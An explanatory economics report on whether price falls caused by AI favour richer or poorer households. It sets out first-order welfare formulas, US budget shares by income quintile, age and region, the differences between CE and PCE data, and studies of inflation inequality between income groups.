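# Whether AI-driven price declines favour rich or poor households

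## How a fall in prices becomes a gain for a household

Artificial intelligence (AI) can lower the cost of some goods and services, mainly those whose cost comes largely from work that software can now do or speed up. If sellers then cut their prices, their customers are better off. The gains are uneven, and whether they favour richer or poorer households depends largely on what each group buys. Economists have known since Ernst Engel's work of 1857 that spending patterns change with income, and the methods they later built to compare inflation between income groups work equally well for falling prices.

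Suppose that AI lets investment advisers cut their fees by 30%, and that savings in warehouses and transport let supermarkets cut their prices by 3%. The cut in fees is ten times as large, but a household without investments gets nothing from it, whereas every household buys food.

AI changes households' living standards through the prices they pay (the price channel) and through their wages, profits and benefits (the income channel). A family whose grocery bill falls by 3% is still worse off if one of its earners loses a job to the same technology.

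### Baskets and budget shares

A household's basket is the mix of goods and services it buys, and a budget share is the fraction of its total spending that goes to one category. *A Distributional PCE Price Index From Aggregate Data* (Hochmuth, Pettersson and Weissert, 2024) sorts goods by how these shares change as total spending rises: a necessity takes a shrinking share, a luxury takes a growing one, and a homothetic good takes the same share at every level of spending. These terms carry no judgement about what people need. Richer households usually spend more dollars on a necessity than poorer ones do, but a smaller share of their total spending. Luxuries can also be ordinary products. *Measuring Growth in Consumer Welfare with Income-Dependent Preferences* (Jaravel and Lashkari, 2023) uses burgers as its example of a necessity and mobile phones as its example of a luxury.

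Preferences are non-homothetic, which means that the mix of goods a household buys changes with its income even when everyone faces the same prices. If preferences were homothetic, rich and poor households would buy the same mix in different amounts, and any price change would help or hurt them all in the same proportion.

A group price index averages price changes, weighting each category by its share of one group's budget. The group is often an income quintile, a fifth of households ranked by income. Official inflation figures normally describe an average basket, but *Distributional Consumer Price Indices* (Jaravel, 2024) builds separate indices for American households by income, age and race. These indices go back to 2002 and are consistent with the official method.

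### The first-order rule

Suppose a household spends $6,000 a year on groceries and grocery prices fall by 3%. It can buy the same food as before and have $180 left over, so $180 is a good first estimate of its gain. Adding up the gains across every category, plus any change in income, gives the total effect in dollars.

Del Canto, Grigsby and colleagues (2024), in *Are Inflationary Shocks Regressive?*, prove a general version. To a first approximation, the dollar value of an economic shock to a household is a sum over present and future years, with later years discounted. One part of the sum is the price channel, which is the percentage change in each price times what the household spends on that good. The other parts are changes in labour income, in income from assets, in the prices of assets the household trades, and in taxes and transfers. A rise in share prices therefore helps households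 that are selling shares, hurts those that are still buying them, and has very little effect on those that just hold them.

Dividing the dollars by total spending turns them into a proportion, and the rule becomes short:

proportional gain ≈ income growth − the sum, over all categories, of (budget share × price change)

A price fall is a negative change, so subtracting it adds to the gain. Strictly, the first term is growth in total spending, which equals income growth if the household saves a steady fraction of its income. John Grigsby, one of the four economists, gave general readers the same test in *Who is most affected by inflation?*, a 2024 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. He asked whether the price of what the household buys rose by more than its income. If both rise by 2%, the household can afford exactly what it could before.

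The rule leaves out the household's own response, such as buying more of whatever became cheaper. People may respond, but the response adds almost nothing to their gain when the price change is small. A household that spends its money sensibly has already arranged its budget so that shifting a dollar from one category to another would bring no extra benefit, and a small price change barely alters that. This result, which economists call the envelope theorem, holds only for small price changes, as the end of this section explains.

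### The gap between rich and poor

Now take a rich and a poor household that face the same price falls, and subtract the poor household's gain from the rich one's. On the price side this leaves:

gap ≈ the sum, over all categories, of (rich share − poor share) × price fall

Each household's budget shares add up to 100%, so an equal percentage fall in every price gives rich and poor households the same proportional gain. The price channel favours the rich when prices fall most in the categories where the rich spend a larger share of their budgets. Economists call a price fall progressive if it gives poorer households the larger proportional gain, and regressive if it gives them the smaller one.

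Suppose, for illustration, that the poor household spends 15% of its budget on groceries and 0.1% on investment advice, while the rich household spends 8% and 2%. The 3% fall in grocery prices is then worth 0.45% of spending to the poor household and 0.24% to the rich one. The 30% cut in advice fees is worth 0.03% and 0.6%. In total the poor household gains 0.48% and the rich one 0.84%, so the price channel favours the rich by 0.36 percentage points, even though cheaper groceries alone favour the poor. Grocery prices would have to fall by about 8% for the two households to gain equally.

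The gap formula applies the same price change to both households within each category, but the changes they face may differ. Chen, Levell and O'Connell (2025), in *Measuring cost of living inequality during an inflation surge*, found that between 2021 and 2023 prices rose faster for lower-quality goods, which poorer households buy disproportionately. Cost savings from AI could also reach some versions of a product before others, which a category average would hide.

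### Dollars, spending and income

So far, gains have mostly been measured as a share of household spending. People also compare them in dollars or as a share of income, and the three measures can give different answers about whether the same price fall favours rich or poor households.

This worked example uses figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026), the yearly release from the Consumer Expenditure Surveys (CE). These surveys are the main American source on what households buy. The three columns on the right show what a 1% fall in all prices would be worth to the average household in each income quintile.

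| Income quintile | Pre-tax income | Spending | Dollars saved | Relative to spending | Relative to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $18,125 | $37,935 | $379 | 1% | 2.1% |
| Second | $46,080 | $51,405 | $514 | 1% | 1.1% |
| Third | $78,584 | $68,983 | $690 | 1% | 0.9% |
| Fourth | $126,349 | $92,250 | $923 | 1% | 0.7% |
| Highest | $286,188 | $159,512 | $1,595 | 1% | 0.6% |

The top quintile gains about four times as many dollars as the bottom quintile. Both gain the same share of their spending, but the bottom quintile gains almost four times as large a share of its income as the top.

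The same figures can be used to work out whether the top or bottom quintile gains more when only one category becomes cheaper. The top quintile saves more dollars if the category's share of its budget is more than about a quarter of the share at the bottom, as it is for many necessities. Relative to spending, the top quintile gains more only if its budget share is larger than the bottom's. Relative to income, it gains more only if its share is more than about 3.8 times as large. So if a category takes twice as large a share of rich budgets as of poor ones, a fall in its price is regressive relative to spending but progressive relative to income.

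### Why the income comparison is shaky

The comparison with income needs the most care of the three. The bottom quintile spends about twice its reported income, which no household can keep up for long without other resources. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Questions and Answers* lists the likely reasons: unemployed people draw on savings, the self-employed record business losses, students live on loans, and retirees run down their investments.

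Crain and Wilson's *Use with caution* (2017) describes the households in the bottom income quintile in 2015. The reference person (roughly, the person who owns or rents the home) was a college student in 13% of them and a retiree in another 33%. About 27% owned a home without a mortgage, compared with 22% of the top quintile. The households were also smaller, averaging 1.7 people against 3.1 at the top. CE income leaves out housing subsidies and other benefits in kind, which makes the bottom quintile look even poorer. A low income in one year is therefore only a rough sign of poverty, and the 2.1% in the table overstates what cheaper goods are worth to, for example, a retired couple with a paid-off house and large savings.

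Spending figures overstate how much high-income households gain at first from lower prices, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Glossary* counts employees' Social Security contributions and payments into private pension plans as expenditure. Personal insurance and pensions made up 12.4% of average spending in 2025. For the top tenth of households by income, the *Expenditures* series on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service, shows $32,918 in pension and Social Security contributions in 2024. Cheaper goods do not reduce these payments, so applying a 1% price fall to all of that group's spending overstates its saving this year by about $329.

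Pension contributions and other savings pay for future consumption, and if prices stay low, that money will buy more when the household spends it. Del Canto and colleagues' sum over future years includes such gains, but a ratio of one year's gain to one year's income does not. The 0.6% at the top is therefore probably too low, just as the 2.1% at the bottom is probably too high. Spending is also an imperfect yardstick, but it varies less from year to year than income does, and it is the base that the first-order rule uses.

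### What the rule leaves out

The rule works well for small price changes, but some of the falls that AI might bring are large. When a price drops a lot, households buy more of the cheaper product, and the rule misses the benefit of the extra purchases. *Consumer Welfare Under Individual Heterogeneity* (2023) estimates that the rule overstates the harm from a 20% rise in food prices by roughly a twentieth.

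The first-order rule understates the gain from a price fall. If demand follows a straight line, the true gain is the first-order gain times (1 + ½ × elasticity × price fall), where the elasticity is the percentage by which purchases rise for each 1% cut in price. With an elasticity of 0.5, the true gain is 5% larger than the first-order gain for a 20% price fall and 20% larger for an 80% fall. With an elasticity of 2, an 80% fall makes it 80% larger. For a service that AI makes nearly free, the first-order figure may be closer to a lower bound than to an estimate.

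Substitution might slightly change who gains more. In the 2023 estimates, the error from ignoring it is larger for food among households that spend more, but larger for services among those that spend less, because high spenders respond less to the price of services. That would shift the gains from cheaper services slightly towards poorer households. But Chen and colleagues found that substitution reduced the rise in living costs during the 2021–2023 inflation surge without reversing the inequality in it, so it would be surprising if substitution alone reversed a large gap in the gains from falling prices.

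Budget shares also change as households get richer. Jaravel and Lashkari correct for this by dividing the usual measure of real growth (spending growth minus share-weighted price changes) by a factor that differs from one whenever inflation varies with income. In their example, phones become much cheaper relative to burgers between 1970 and 2020, while households grow richer and want more phones. Conventional measures therefore understate the growth in living standards at 1970 prices and overstate it at 2020 prices. With 2019 as the base year, the correction lowers American growth in real consumption per household between 1955 and 2019 from 2.07% to 1.89% a year. The correction hardly matters over a year or two, because it builds up only with distance from the base year.

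In the model in *Inequality and Measured Growth* (Oberfield, 2023), poorer households permanently face higher measured inflation than richer ones, yet everyone's welfare improves at the same rate. As their incomes grow, poorer households start buying goods that became cheaper while richer households were buying them, and a price index based on what households buy now misses that benefit. If the argument carries over to AI, a cheaper investment adviser benefits a household that will have investments in ten years' time. The size of the benefit depends on whether the household's income grows. The model assumes that every household's income grows at the same pace, which is a strong assumption for the years in which AI spreads through the labour market.

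Finally, the rule gives no weight to products that a household did not buy before. A family that has never paid a lawyer has a budget share of zero for legal advice, so its calculated gain from cheaper advice is zero, even if it starts asking a free AI tool about its lease.

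## What households spend on, by income, age and region

Most American spending goes on a few large categories, and AI does only a small part of the work of producing what households buy in most of them. In the 2025 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, housing took 33.9% of the average household's spending, transport 16.5%, food 13.0% and health care 7.9%. The combined share for food and housing, 46.9%, was the largest in 15 years, according to Hong's *Americans now spend nearly half of their budgets on food and housing* (2026). Who gains from a price fall depends on how these shares differ between rich and poor households, which the averages don't show.

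### Budget shares by income

The shares below leave out the survey component that contains pension and Social Security contributions. The surveys count these contributions as spending, but cheaper goods do not reduce them, and they grow with earnings. The component took about 2% of spending in the bottom quintile in 2024 and about 18% in the top one, so including it makes every other category look smaller at the top than it is. Clothing, for example, takes about the same share of rich and poor budgets when the component is excluded, but looks like a necessity when it is included. The component also holds a little life insurance ($575 of $9,797 for the average household in 2024).

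The 2025 release gives spending by category only for the average household, so the quintile columns are for 2024. They are calculated from the annual report by Meyers, Paulin and Thiel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which gives each quintile's change in spending in both dollars and percent. For example, housing costs in the bottom quintile rose by $620, or 4.4%, which puts them at about $14,700 in 2024. Where the percentage change was too close to zero for this method, the missing figure is calculated from the average for all households. Several of the 2024 levels come directly from FRED, and each quintile's total spending comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025). The results should be accurate to within a point or so for housing and transport, and closer for most other categories.

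| Share of spending, without pension contributions (%) | All households, 2025 | Lowest quintile, 2024 | Middle quintile, 2024 | Highest quintile, 2024 | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, including utilities | 39 | 43 | 40 | 36 | 0.8 |
| Transport | 19 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 1.3 |
| Food at home | 9.0 | 11 | 9.6 | 7.6 | 0.7 |
| Food away from home | 5.8 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| Health care | 9.0 | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.1 | 0.8 |
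| Entertainment | 5.7 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Clothing | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Education | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Miscellaneous | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Personal care | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Tobacco | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Gifts and donations, alcohol and reading make up the rest.

A ratio below one in the last column marks a necessity, and a ratio above one marks a luxury. Groceries, housing and health care are necessities, and tobacco is an extreme case. Entertainment, education, restaurant meals and transport are luxuries. Transport's share of spending rises sharply between the bottom and the middle, then hardly changes. Many of the poorest households have no car, while nearly all those in the middle have one. TD Economics, the research arm of a Canadian bank, uses broader categories and also finds that the share spent on essentials falls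 as income rises, from 61% in the lowest income group to 57% in the next and 42% in the highest. The share is higher than before the pandemic for the lowest group and slightly lower for the highest.

These ratios are mild. A 10% fall in grocery prices would be worth about 1.1% of spending to the bottom quintile and 0.8% to the top one, while a 10% fall in entertainment prices would be worth about 0.4% and 0.6%. Which group gains more relative to spending therefore depends on the category. Relative to income, a price fall would favour the top quintile only if the category's share in this table were about 4.5 times as large at the top as at the bottom (about 3.8 times with pension contributions left in). No category comes close, so cheaper goods in any of these broad categories would help poorer households more as a proportion of income, subject to the doubts about reported income in the bottom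 quintile.

The table gives the least detail on the services that AI seems most likely to make cheaper. Legal fees, accounting fees and bank charges have no row of their own. The surveys include them in "miscellaneous", along with funerals, union dues and some interest charges, and the whole category accounts for less than 2% of spending in each of the three quintiles. Insurance is split across categories, with health insurance under health care ($4,310 per household in 2025), car insurance under transport and home insurance under housing.

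Electricity and phone service are also hidden because the surveys count them as housing. Together with gas, water and other fuels, they cost the average household $4,931 in 2025, or 6.9% of spending excluding pension contributions. The top quintile spends roughly four times as much in total as the bottom quintile, but because these services are necessities, it does not use four times as much electricity or phone service, even though richer households may have larger homes to cool and more phones on their plans.

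The gap between rich and poor households' spending also varies within broad categories. In New York State in 2022–23, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics table, the top fifth of households spent 3.4 times as much as the bottom fifth on housing ($48,361 against $14,198) but 7.6 times as much on food away from home ($8,987 against $1,185). Housing includes rent, which takes a larger share of poor households' budgets than of rich ones', as well as hotel rooms and second homes, on which poor households spend little.

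Estimates for the small categories are also noisy. Between 2023 and 2024, Meyers and colleagues show spending on education rising by 15.8% in the bottom quintile, falling by 23.6% in the middle one and rising by 22.7% in the fourth. Households' habits do not change that much in a year. A few families in the sample with large tuition bills can move the average a long way, so the education row is a better guide to the direction of the difference between quintiles than to its size. The big categories are steadier. Food took between 12.4% and 12.9% of all spending, including pension contributions, in every year from 2021 to 2024, and housing took between 33.0% and 33.8%. This is the main reason to trust the 2024 quintile shares as a guide to 2025.

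### Age, and how it hides inside income

Of all spending categories, health care changes most with age. In 2022, households with someone on Medicare, the public insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, spent 13.6% of their budgets on it, or about $7,000 out of $51,800. Other households spent 6.5%, or about $4,900 out of $74,100. *Medicare Households Spend More on Health Care Than Other Households* (2024), by the health policy organisation KFF, is the source of these figures. In the Bureau's tables by age, health care takes roughly 5% of spending where the reference person is under 35, 7% between 35 and 64, and 13% from 65 on.

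Unlike medical care, education takes a smaller share of spending in older households, around 2% before 65 and under 1% after. Before 65, the share peaks first among students and again among parents in their late forties and early fifties with children at college. A fall in the price of tuition or tutoring would therefore do almost nothing for most retired households, while a fall in the price of medical care would be worth about twice as much to them as to everyone else, relative to spending. These comparisons cover only what households pay themselves, not the rest of the medical bill.

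These age differences affect the comparison by income, because poorer households are older and smaller. A Bureau of Labor Statistics table for Texas in 2022–23 shows that in the bottom fifth of households by income, the reference person was 55.9 years old on average, and the average household had 1.8 members, including 0.6 earners and 0.5 people over 65. In the top fifth, the reference person was 47.0 years old on average, and the average household had 3.2 members, including 2.0 earners and 0.2 people over 65.

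Part of the apparent gap between rich and poor in the health care row is therefore a difference between old and young. A low-income working-age family probably spends a smaller share on health care than the 9.8% in the table, and a retired couple in the same quintile a larger one. Age also affects the education row, where the bottom quintile's share is twice that of the middle quintile, probably in large part because the bottom quintile includes college students. If AI made tutoring and course materials cheaper, much of the bottom quintile's measured gain would go to students whose low incomes are temporary.

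### Where people live

Spending differs between regions mostly because incomes do. In 2023–24 the average household spent $91,079 a year in the West, $85,515 in the Northeast, $73,654 in the Midwest and $69,373 in the South (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025). Western households spent 31% more than Southern ones, and their pre-tax income was also 31% higher. Vehicle and home ownership also vary by region. Households own an average of 1.6 vehicles in the Northeast and 2.1 in the West, and 69% of Midwestern households own their homes, compared with 61% of Western ones.

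Housing spending varies more by region than spending in any other category. The poorest fifth of Californian households spent $18,157 a year on housing in 2022–23, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about $4,000 more than the poorest fifth spent nationally in 2023. Rent and other shelter costs made up $12,715 of the Californian total. Poor households in California do not have much more money than those elsewhere, so higher rent leaves them less to spend on other things, and they gain less when the prices of those things fall.

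Urban and rural households differ in the same way. *Expenditures of urban and rural households in 2011* (Hawk, 2013) found that urban households spent 18% more than rural ones and that housing accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. Rural households spent a larger share of their budgets on driving because distances are long and there are few buses. The data are old, but the reasons for these differences remain. Energy bills depend on climate as well as income, and air conditioning raises electricity use in the South.

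Two studies found that the effect of these differences on living standards depends on a household's income. Rebecca Diamond and Enrico Moretti, in *Where is Standard of Living the Highest?* (2021), used card payments, bank transfers, cheques and cash withdrawals of about 5% of American households in 2014. They built a separate price index for each income group in each commuting zone (a cluster of counties where people live and work), then divided spending by that index to measure how much people could consume. Low-income residents of the most affordable zone consumed 74% more than low-income residents of the most expensive one.

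Diamond and Moretti then allowed for the higher pay in expensive cities. For college graduates, it roughly cancels the higher prices, so their consumption has almost no relation to the local cost of living. People without a degree consume less in expensive cities because their pay doesn't rise enough to offset the prices. Diamond and Moretti estimate that a high school dropout who moves from the most affordable zone to the least affordable loses 26.9% of consumption. This measure covers only market goods, not schools, safety, weather or other local amenities.

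Jessie Handbury's *Are Poor Cities Cheap for Everyone?* (2021) looks at groceries alone, in far more detail. Its price indices cover thousands of products and let tastes vary with income, so the same selection of groceries can be worth more to households at one income level than at another. Moving from a poor city to a wealthy one raises the value of a grocery dollar by about 40% more for high-income households than for low-income ones. Most of the difference comes from which products the shops stock, and much less comes from differences in what chains charge for the same item in different places.

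Handbury's effect is large but applies to a category that makes up 8% to 11% of spending. The housing effect in Diamond and Moretti's data probably matters more for most poor households. The two effects reinforce each other, though, because wealthy cities have expensive housing and shops that cater to the wealthy. If savings from AI appeared first where richer customers shop, a national average grocery price would not reflect this.

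### Britain, India and the very poor

In other countries, the pattern is clearest for food. *Food statistics in your pocket*, a regular publication of the British government's food department, reports that food takes about 11% of the average UK household's spending and about 14% of the poorest fifth's. The share falls with income about as steeply as it does in the United States. Unlike American households, British households pay for little of their health care themselves, because taxes fund the National Health Service, and it takes under 2% of their spending. If AI lowered hospital costs, an American household could get a smaller bill, while a British one could get a shorter wait or lower taxes, neither of which household spending data would record.

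The Indian government's Household Consumption Expenditure Survey for 2023–24 found that food accounted for 47% of spending in rural areas and about 40% in cities, where people are richer. *The Economic Lives of the Poor* (2007), by Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, used surveys from 13 countries and found that food made up between 56% and 78% of spending among rural people living on about a dollar a day.

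At those shares, a 5% fall in food prices would be worth around 3% of spending to a very poor rural household, while legal or financial services could become free without changing its measured living costs. Whether AI can lower food prices there depends at least as much on seeds, weather, roads and fertiliser as on office work.

### What the surveys leave out

The Consumer Expenditure Surveys (CE) cover what households pay out of their own pockets. Personal Consumption Expenditures (PCE), the measure in the national accounts, also include what others pay on their behalf, such as an employer's share of a worker's health insurance premium or a Medicare payment for an operation. Health care services make up about a sixth of PCE, about twice the share of CE spending that goes to all health care. Total PCE was close to $20 trillion in 2024, or about $145,000 per household using the CE's household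 count, while average household spending in the CE was roughly $78,500.

Third-party payment explains only some of that gap. PCE also counts the rent homeowners would pay to live in their own homes, while the CE counts their mortgage interest, property tax, insurance and repairs. A retired couple with a paid-off house therefore has a low housing share in the CE and a high one in PCE. Some of the rest comes from spending that households don't report. *Is the Consumer Expenditure Survey Representative by Income?* (John Sabelhaus and colleagues, 2015) found that the very highest-income households are less likely to answer the survey, and that those who do answer report suspiciously low spending for their incomes. If the missing spending is mostly on luxuries, these households spend a larger share on luxuries than the table shows.

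Banking shows the difference between PCE and the CE most clearly. If a household keeps $5,000 in a current account that pays no interest while safe investments pay 4%, it gives up $200 a year in return for the bank handling its payments without a fee. PCE counts roughly that $200 as spending on financial services, but the CE records none of it. The CE also omits fund managers' fees, which come out of investors' returns, while PCE counts many of them. Financial services and insurance make up around 7% of PCE, far more than the small amount of bank and accounting fees in the CE's miscellaneous row. Because richer households hold most of the deposits and nearly all of the funds, the CE understates both how much households spend on finance and how much of a luxury it is.

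The CE is better for measuring what a household will notice in its bank balance this month, while PCE is better for asking who eventually benefits when a service becomes cheaper to produce. But researchers using PCE have to assign each dollar that employers and governments pay to some household, and the national accounts don't record which. Some researchers combine the two measures. Alexandrov, in *Affordability and Household Expenses, Big and Small*, adds third-party spending on health care and education, and credit card interest, to the CE figures for 2013 to 2024. The paper comes from a bankers' trade association, which has a stake in how household finances look, but it uses public federal data that anyone can check.

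Both sources are also limited because the Bureau's tables give "population means", which average over all households, including those that bought none of the item. Most families pay no legal fees in a given year, for example, while a few pay thousands for a divorce or an estate, so the average share describes neither group. If AI halved the cost of a contested divorce, a few households would gain a great deal and the rest nothing, but the averages would show a tiny gain for everyone.

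Averages within a category also mislead. The CE has one figure for food away from home, which combines fast food with expensive restaurants, and one for clothing, which combines cheap and expensive brands. Two households that each spend 3.3% of their budget on clothing may therefore face quite different price changes. Handbury's product-level data capture these differences for groceries, but household surveys cannot capture them for most other categories.

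Ranking households by income may also hide the effect of wealth on spending. Horwich (2026), in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*, reviewed American measures of spending by income group for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Some show a steep split between rich and poor since the pandemic, while others show no obvious split. Horwich notes that the measures could miss how far wealth, more than income, drives spending among the richest households. A retired investor with a modest taxable income and a large portfolio ranks in the middle of the CE by income but pays for investment advice like someone at the top.

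The 2025 survey also has problems specific to that year. The Census Bureau collected no data in October and November because federal funding lapsed, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics reweighted the remaining months to compensate. It also changed its source for one part of vehicle expenses, which helps explain a 13.3% rise in that line, and updated the areas it samples. These problems should have little effect on the large spending shares, but they make small changes between 2024 and 2025 less reliable.

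## Why inflation has differed between rich and poor households

In the United States, prices have usually risen a few tenths of a percentage point a year faster for poorer households than for richer ones. Economists disagree about how large the gap is and whether it still exists. They know more about its causes. One that matters for AI is that firms have aimed many of their new products at richer buyers, and prices in those markets have then risen more slowly.

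### Measuring inflation by income

Jaravel builds his distributional indices from the price changes and weights of the official CPI, using the CE to divide each item's weight among groups of households. If the richest 5% of households do a quarter of all spending on cars, he assigns them a quarter of the weight on cars. He then rescales each group's weights to add up to 100% and applies the official formula. The public data give him 204 price series, fewer than the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses internally, but his index for all households is almost indistinguishable from the official one.

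By this measure, prices rose by about 84% between January 2002 and December 2023 for households at the bottom of the income distribution and by about 69% for those at the top, a gap of about 0.4 percentage points a year.

The inflation gap between rich and poor households substantially changes estimates of how much inequality has grown. With the official CPI, real income grew by 7.8% in the bottom quintile and 24.6% in the top quintile between 2002 and 2019, so the ratio of top to bottom incomes rose by 15.6%. When Jaravel adjusts each group's income with its own price index, growth is 2.4% at the bottom and 25.5% at the top, and the ratio rises by 22.6%. For income after taxes and benefits, the ratio fell by 2% with a common index but rose by 3.8% with separate ones.

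Five categories account for over 60% of the inflation gap between the bottom and top quintiles from 2002 to 2023.

| Category | Share of the inflation gap | Weight in the CPI | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent, including the rent that homeowners would pay for their own homes | 24.2% | 29.4% | Rose faster than average; larger share of poor budgets |
| New, used and leased vehicles | 15.8% | 5.5% | Rose more slowly than average; larger share of rich budgets |
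| Airline fares | 9.2% | 0.8% | Rose more slowly than average; larger share of rich budgets |
| Cigarettes | 6.5% | 0.8% | Taxes pushed up prices; larger share of poor budgets |
| Electricity | 6.0% | 2.9% | Rose faster than average; larger share of poor budgets |

Airline fares make up less than 1% of the CPI but explain 9% of the inflation gap between rich and poor households. A small category can have a large effect if richer households buy most of it and its price moves very differently from other prices. AI might create roughly this situation in some professional services. Cheaper flights, cars, computers and software widened the gap without making anything more expensive for the poor.

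Older households have also faced higher inflation. Between 2002 and 2023, the price index for households headed by someone over 65 rose 5 percentage points more than the official CPI. The index for those over 75 rose about 10 points more than the index for those aged 25 to 34. Differences by race were smaller, and urban and rural households had nearly the same inflation over the whole period.

BLS now reweights the CPI in much the same way. The research indices on its *R-CPI-I and R-C-CPI-I Homepage* begin in December 2005 and rank households by income adjusted for household size, which puts fewer people who live alone in the bottom quintile. Luduvice, Truss-Williams and Walker (2025), in *Did Inflation Affect Households Differently?*, report that by December 2024 prices had risen by 65.6% for the bottom quintile and 57.5% for the top one, a gap of about 0.27 points a year. The chained version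 of the BLS index, which accounts for households switching to products that become relatively cheaper, shows rises of 58.1% and 46% by December 2023, a gap of about 0.45 points a year.

Hochmuth and colleagues built a much longer series from PCE prices for 71 product groups from 1959 to 2023. They had no household budget survey for most of those years, so they used national spending totals and one recent estimate of how spending varies across households to infer how baskets differ. Inflation was 0.39 percentage points a year higher for the tenth of households that spend least than for the tenth that spend most. Over the 65 years, the cost of living rose a cumulative 30% more for the low spenders.

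### How large the gap is, and whether it has lasted

*Rethinking Inflation Heterogeneity* (Gindelsky and Martin, 2025) also used PCE prices and found a much smaller gap. Between 2000 and 2023, inflation averaged 2.28% a year for the bottom quintile and 2.21% for the top one. The fourth quintile had the lowest rate, 2.15%, so the largest difference between any two quintiles was 0.13 points. For the same years, Jaravel's CPI-based indices give 2.76% at the bottom and 2.47% at the top, a gap of 0.29 points.

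Financial services explain much of the disagreement among estimates. Financial services and insurance make up 11.0% of the top quintile's spending in PCE and 4.5% of the bottom quintile's, and their prices rose by 3.4% a year, compared with 2.2% for all products. The CPI leaves out most of this spending. Between 2000 and 2012, inflation was still about 0.3 points a year higher for the bottom tenth of households than for the top tenth, mainly because of fuel, food and housing. Between 2012 and 2023, the pattern reversed as financial services became more expensive.

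That reversal depends on how banks' unpriced services are divided among households, which nobody can observe directly. Gindelsky and Martin divide them in proportion to the assets households hold, so most go to the richest. They point to a parallel study by Dorian Carloni that divides them by reported household spending and finds persistently higher inflation for poor households. Assets look like the better guide because banks earn more from large balances. If AI made financial services cheaper, it would remove what closed the inflation gap in these figures.

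Studies of shorter periods also disagree. Hartley and Mejia (2024), in *Inflation Inequality Across Time and Space in the United States*, built a dataset going back to 1978 and found slightly higher inflation for low-income households, but apparently only between the late 1990s and 2012. Jaravel, however, extended his indices back to 1983 and found that prices rose faster for poorer households in the 1980s and 1990s too. Chien, Lin and Tsai (2026), in *U.S. Inflation Inequality between 2010 and 2023*, found that the gap stayed stable or shrank compared with earlier years, although average inflation was higher and more volatile.

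The measured inflation gap between rich and poor households depends partly on how finely a study divides up spending and which goods it includes. When Hochmuth and colleagues repeated their calculation with 15 categories instead of 71, the gap fell by more than half. Broad categories tend to understate the gap because they combine products whose prices behave differently. Leaving out durable goods, such as cars and appliances, also reduced the gap, from 0.39 to 0.17 percentage points a year.

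| Source | Period | Households compared | Extra inflation for the poorer group, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaravel | 2002–2023 | Bottom and top of the income distribution | 0.41 |
| BLS, standard index | 2005–2024 | Bottom and top income quintiles | 0.27 |
| BLS, chained index | 2005–2023 | Bottom and top income quintiles | 0.45 |
| Hochmuth and colleagues | 1959–2023 | Bottom and top tenths by spending | 0.39 |
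| Gindelsky and Martin | 2000–2023 | Bottom and top income quintiles | 0.07 |

The two BLS figures are calculated from the cumulative totals above. Inflation was higher for the poorer group in every row, but the evidence is much stronger for the 2000s than for the years since 2012.

### The same category, different products

In all these estimates, rich and poor households face the same price change within a category, and only their budget shares differ. BLS warns that its indices by income have this limitation, because they use the same shops, rental units and prices for everyone. *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations* (Jaravel, 2018) avoids it by using barcode data. From 2004 to 2015, about 50,000 American households scanned the barcoded products they bought for Nielsen, a market research company, and reported their incomes. Most of the products were food, drink and other goods sold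 in grocery stores, drug stores and department stores.

Jaravel first looked at products on sale in two consecutive years. Their prices rose by 1.87% a year for the bottom income quintile and 1.21% for the top quintile, a gap of 0.66 percentage points. Five different index formulas gave almost the same gap. It existed before, during and after the 2007–2009 recession, and within each of six age groups, so it does not simply reflect the number of retired people in the bottom quintile.

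Jaravel then counted the benefit of new products. The top quintile spent close to 10% of its money on products that had just appeared, and the bottom quintile about 8%, while both spent about 2% on products that were about to disappear. To express the benefit of wider choice as an equivalent price cut, he had to estimate how readily shoppers swap one product for another, because a new product is worth little to people who find it much like the old ones. With his preferred estimates, the inflation gap grows to 0.88 percentage points a year. Other assumptions put it between about 0.74 and 1.01, but new products favour richer households under all of them.

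Barcoded products of this kind cover at most about 13% of household spending. For the full basket, Jaravel matched 256 Consumer Expenditure Survey categories to CPI prices and found an inflation gap between rich and poor households of 0.37 percentage points a year over the same period. When he merged the 256 categories into 22, about 80% of the gap disappeared.

O'Flaherty (2026) argues that even precise averages for income groups miss much of the variation in inflation, because households with the same income buy different products. She used barcode data on groceries to calculate inflation for each household, and found this household-level detail essential for seeing how far inflation rates diverged in 2021 and 2022.

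### How growing demand lowers prices

Jaravel attributes the gap to high incomes growing fastest as the economy grows, which makes spending on premium products rise faster than spending on basic ones. Firms launch more products in growing markets because it is easier to recover the cost of a launch there. The new products take customers from existing ones, whose sellers respond by cutting their markups (the amount by which price exceeds cost). Households that buy premium products therefore get more choice and lower inflation, while households that buy basic ones get little of either.

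For example, sales of organic food grew by 11.2% a year between 2004 and 2015, against 2.8% for all food, as demand from higher-income households rose. Organic spinach cost 60% more than ordinary spinach in 2004, but only 7% more in 2015.

Fast-growing markets had more new products and lower inflation in Jaravel's data, but that alone does not show that demand was the cause. A product may sell more because it has become better or cheaper. Jaravel therefore used population change, which shifts demand for reasons unrelated to the product itself.

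Jaravel calculated how population changes should affect demand for 8,600 narrow groups of products, such as the most expensive tenth of one type of cheese. For example, if people over 65 buy half of all tea, and their number grows by 4% a year while the number of other buyers stays the same, demand for tea should grow by about 2% a year, whatever happens to its price or quality. He divided the population into 7,326 groups by age, education, race, state and whether they had children. He held each group's buying patterns fixed at those of 2004 to 2006, so that only the size of the groups could change predicted demand. Economists call this a shift-share design because it combines shifts in the population with each group's share of a product's sales.

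Where population change made demand grow one percentage point a year faster, inflation was 0.42 points lower on existing products and 0.62 points lower when new products were included. In the example, tea prices would rise 0.84 points a year more slowly than those of a similar product with constant demand.

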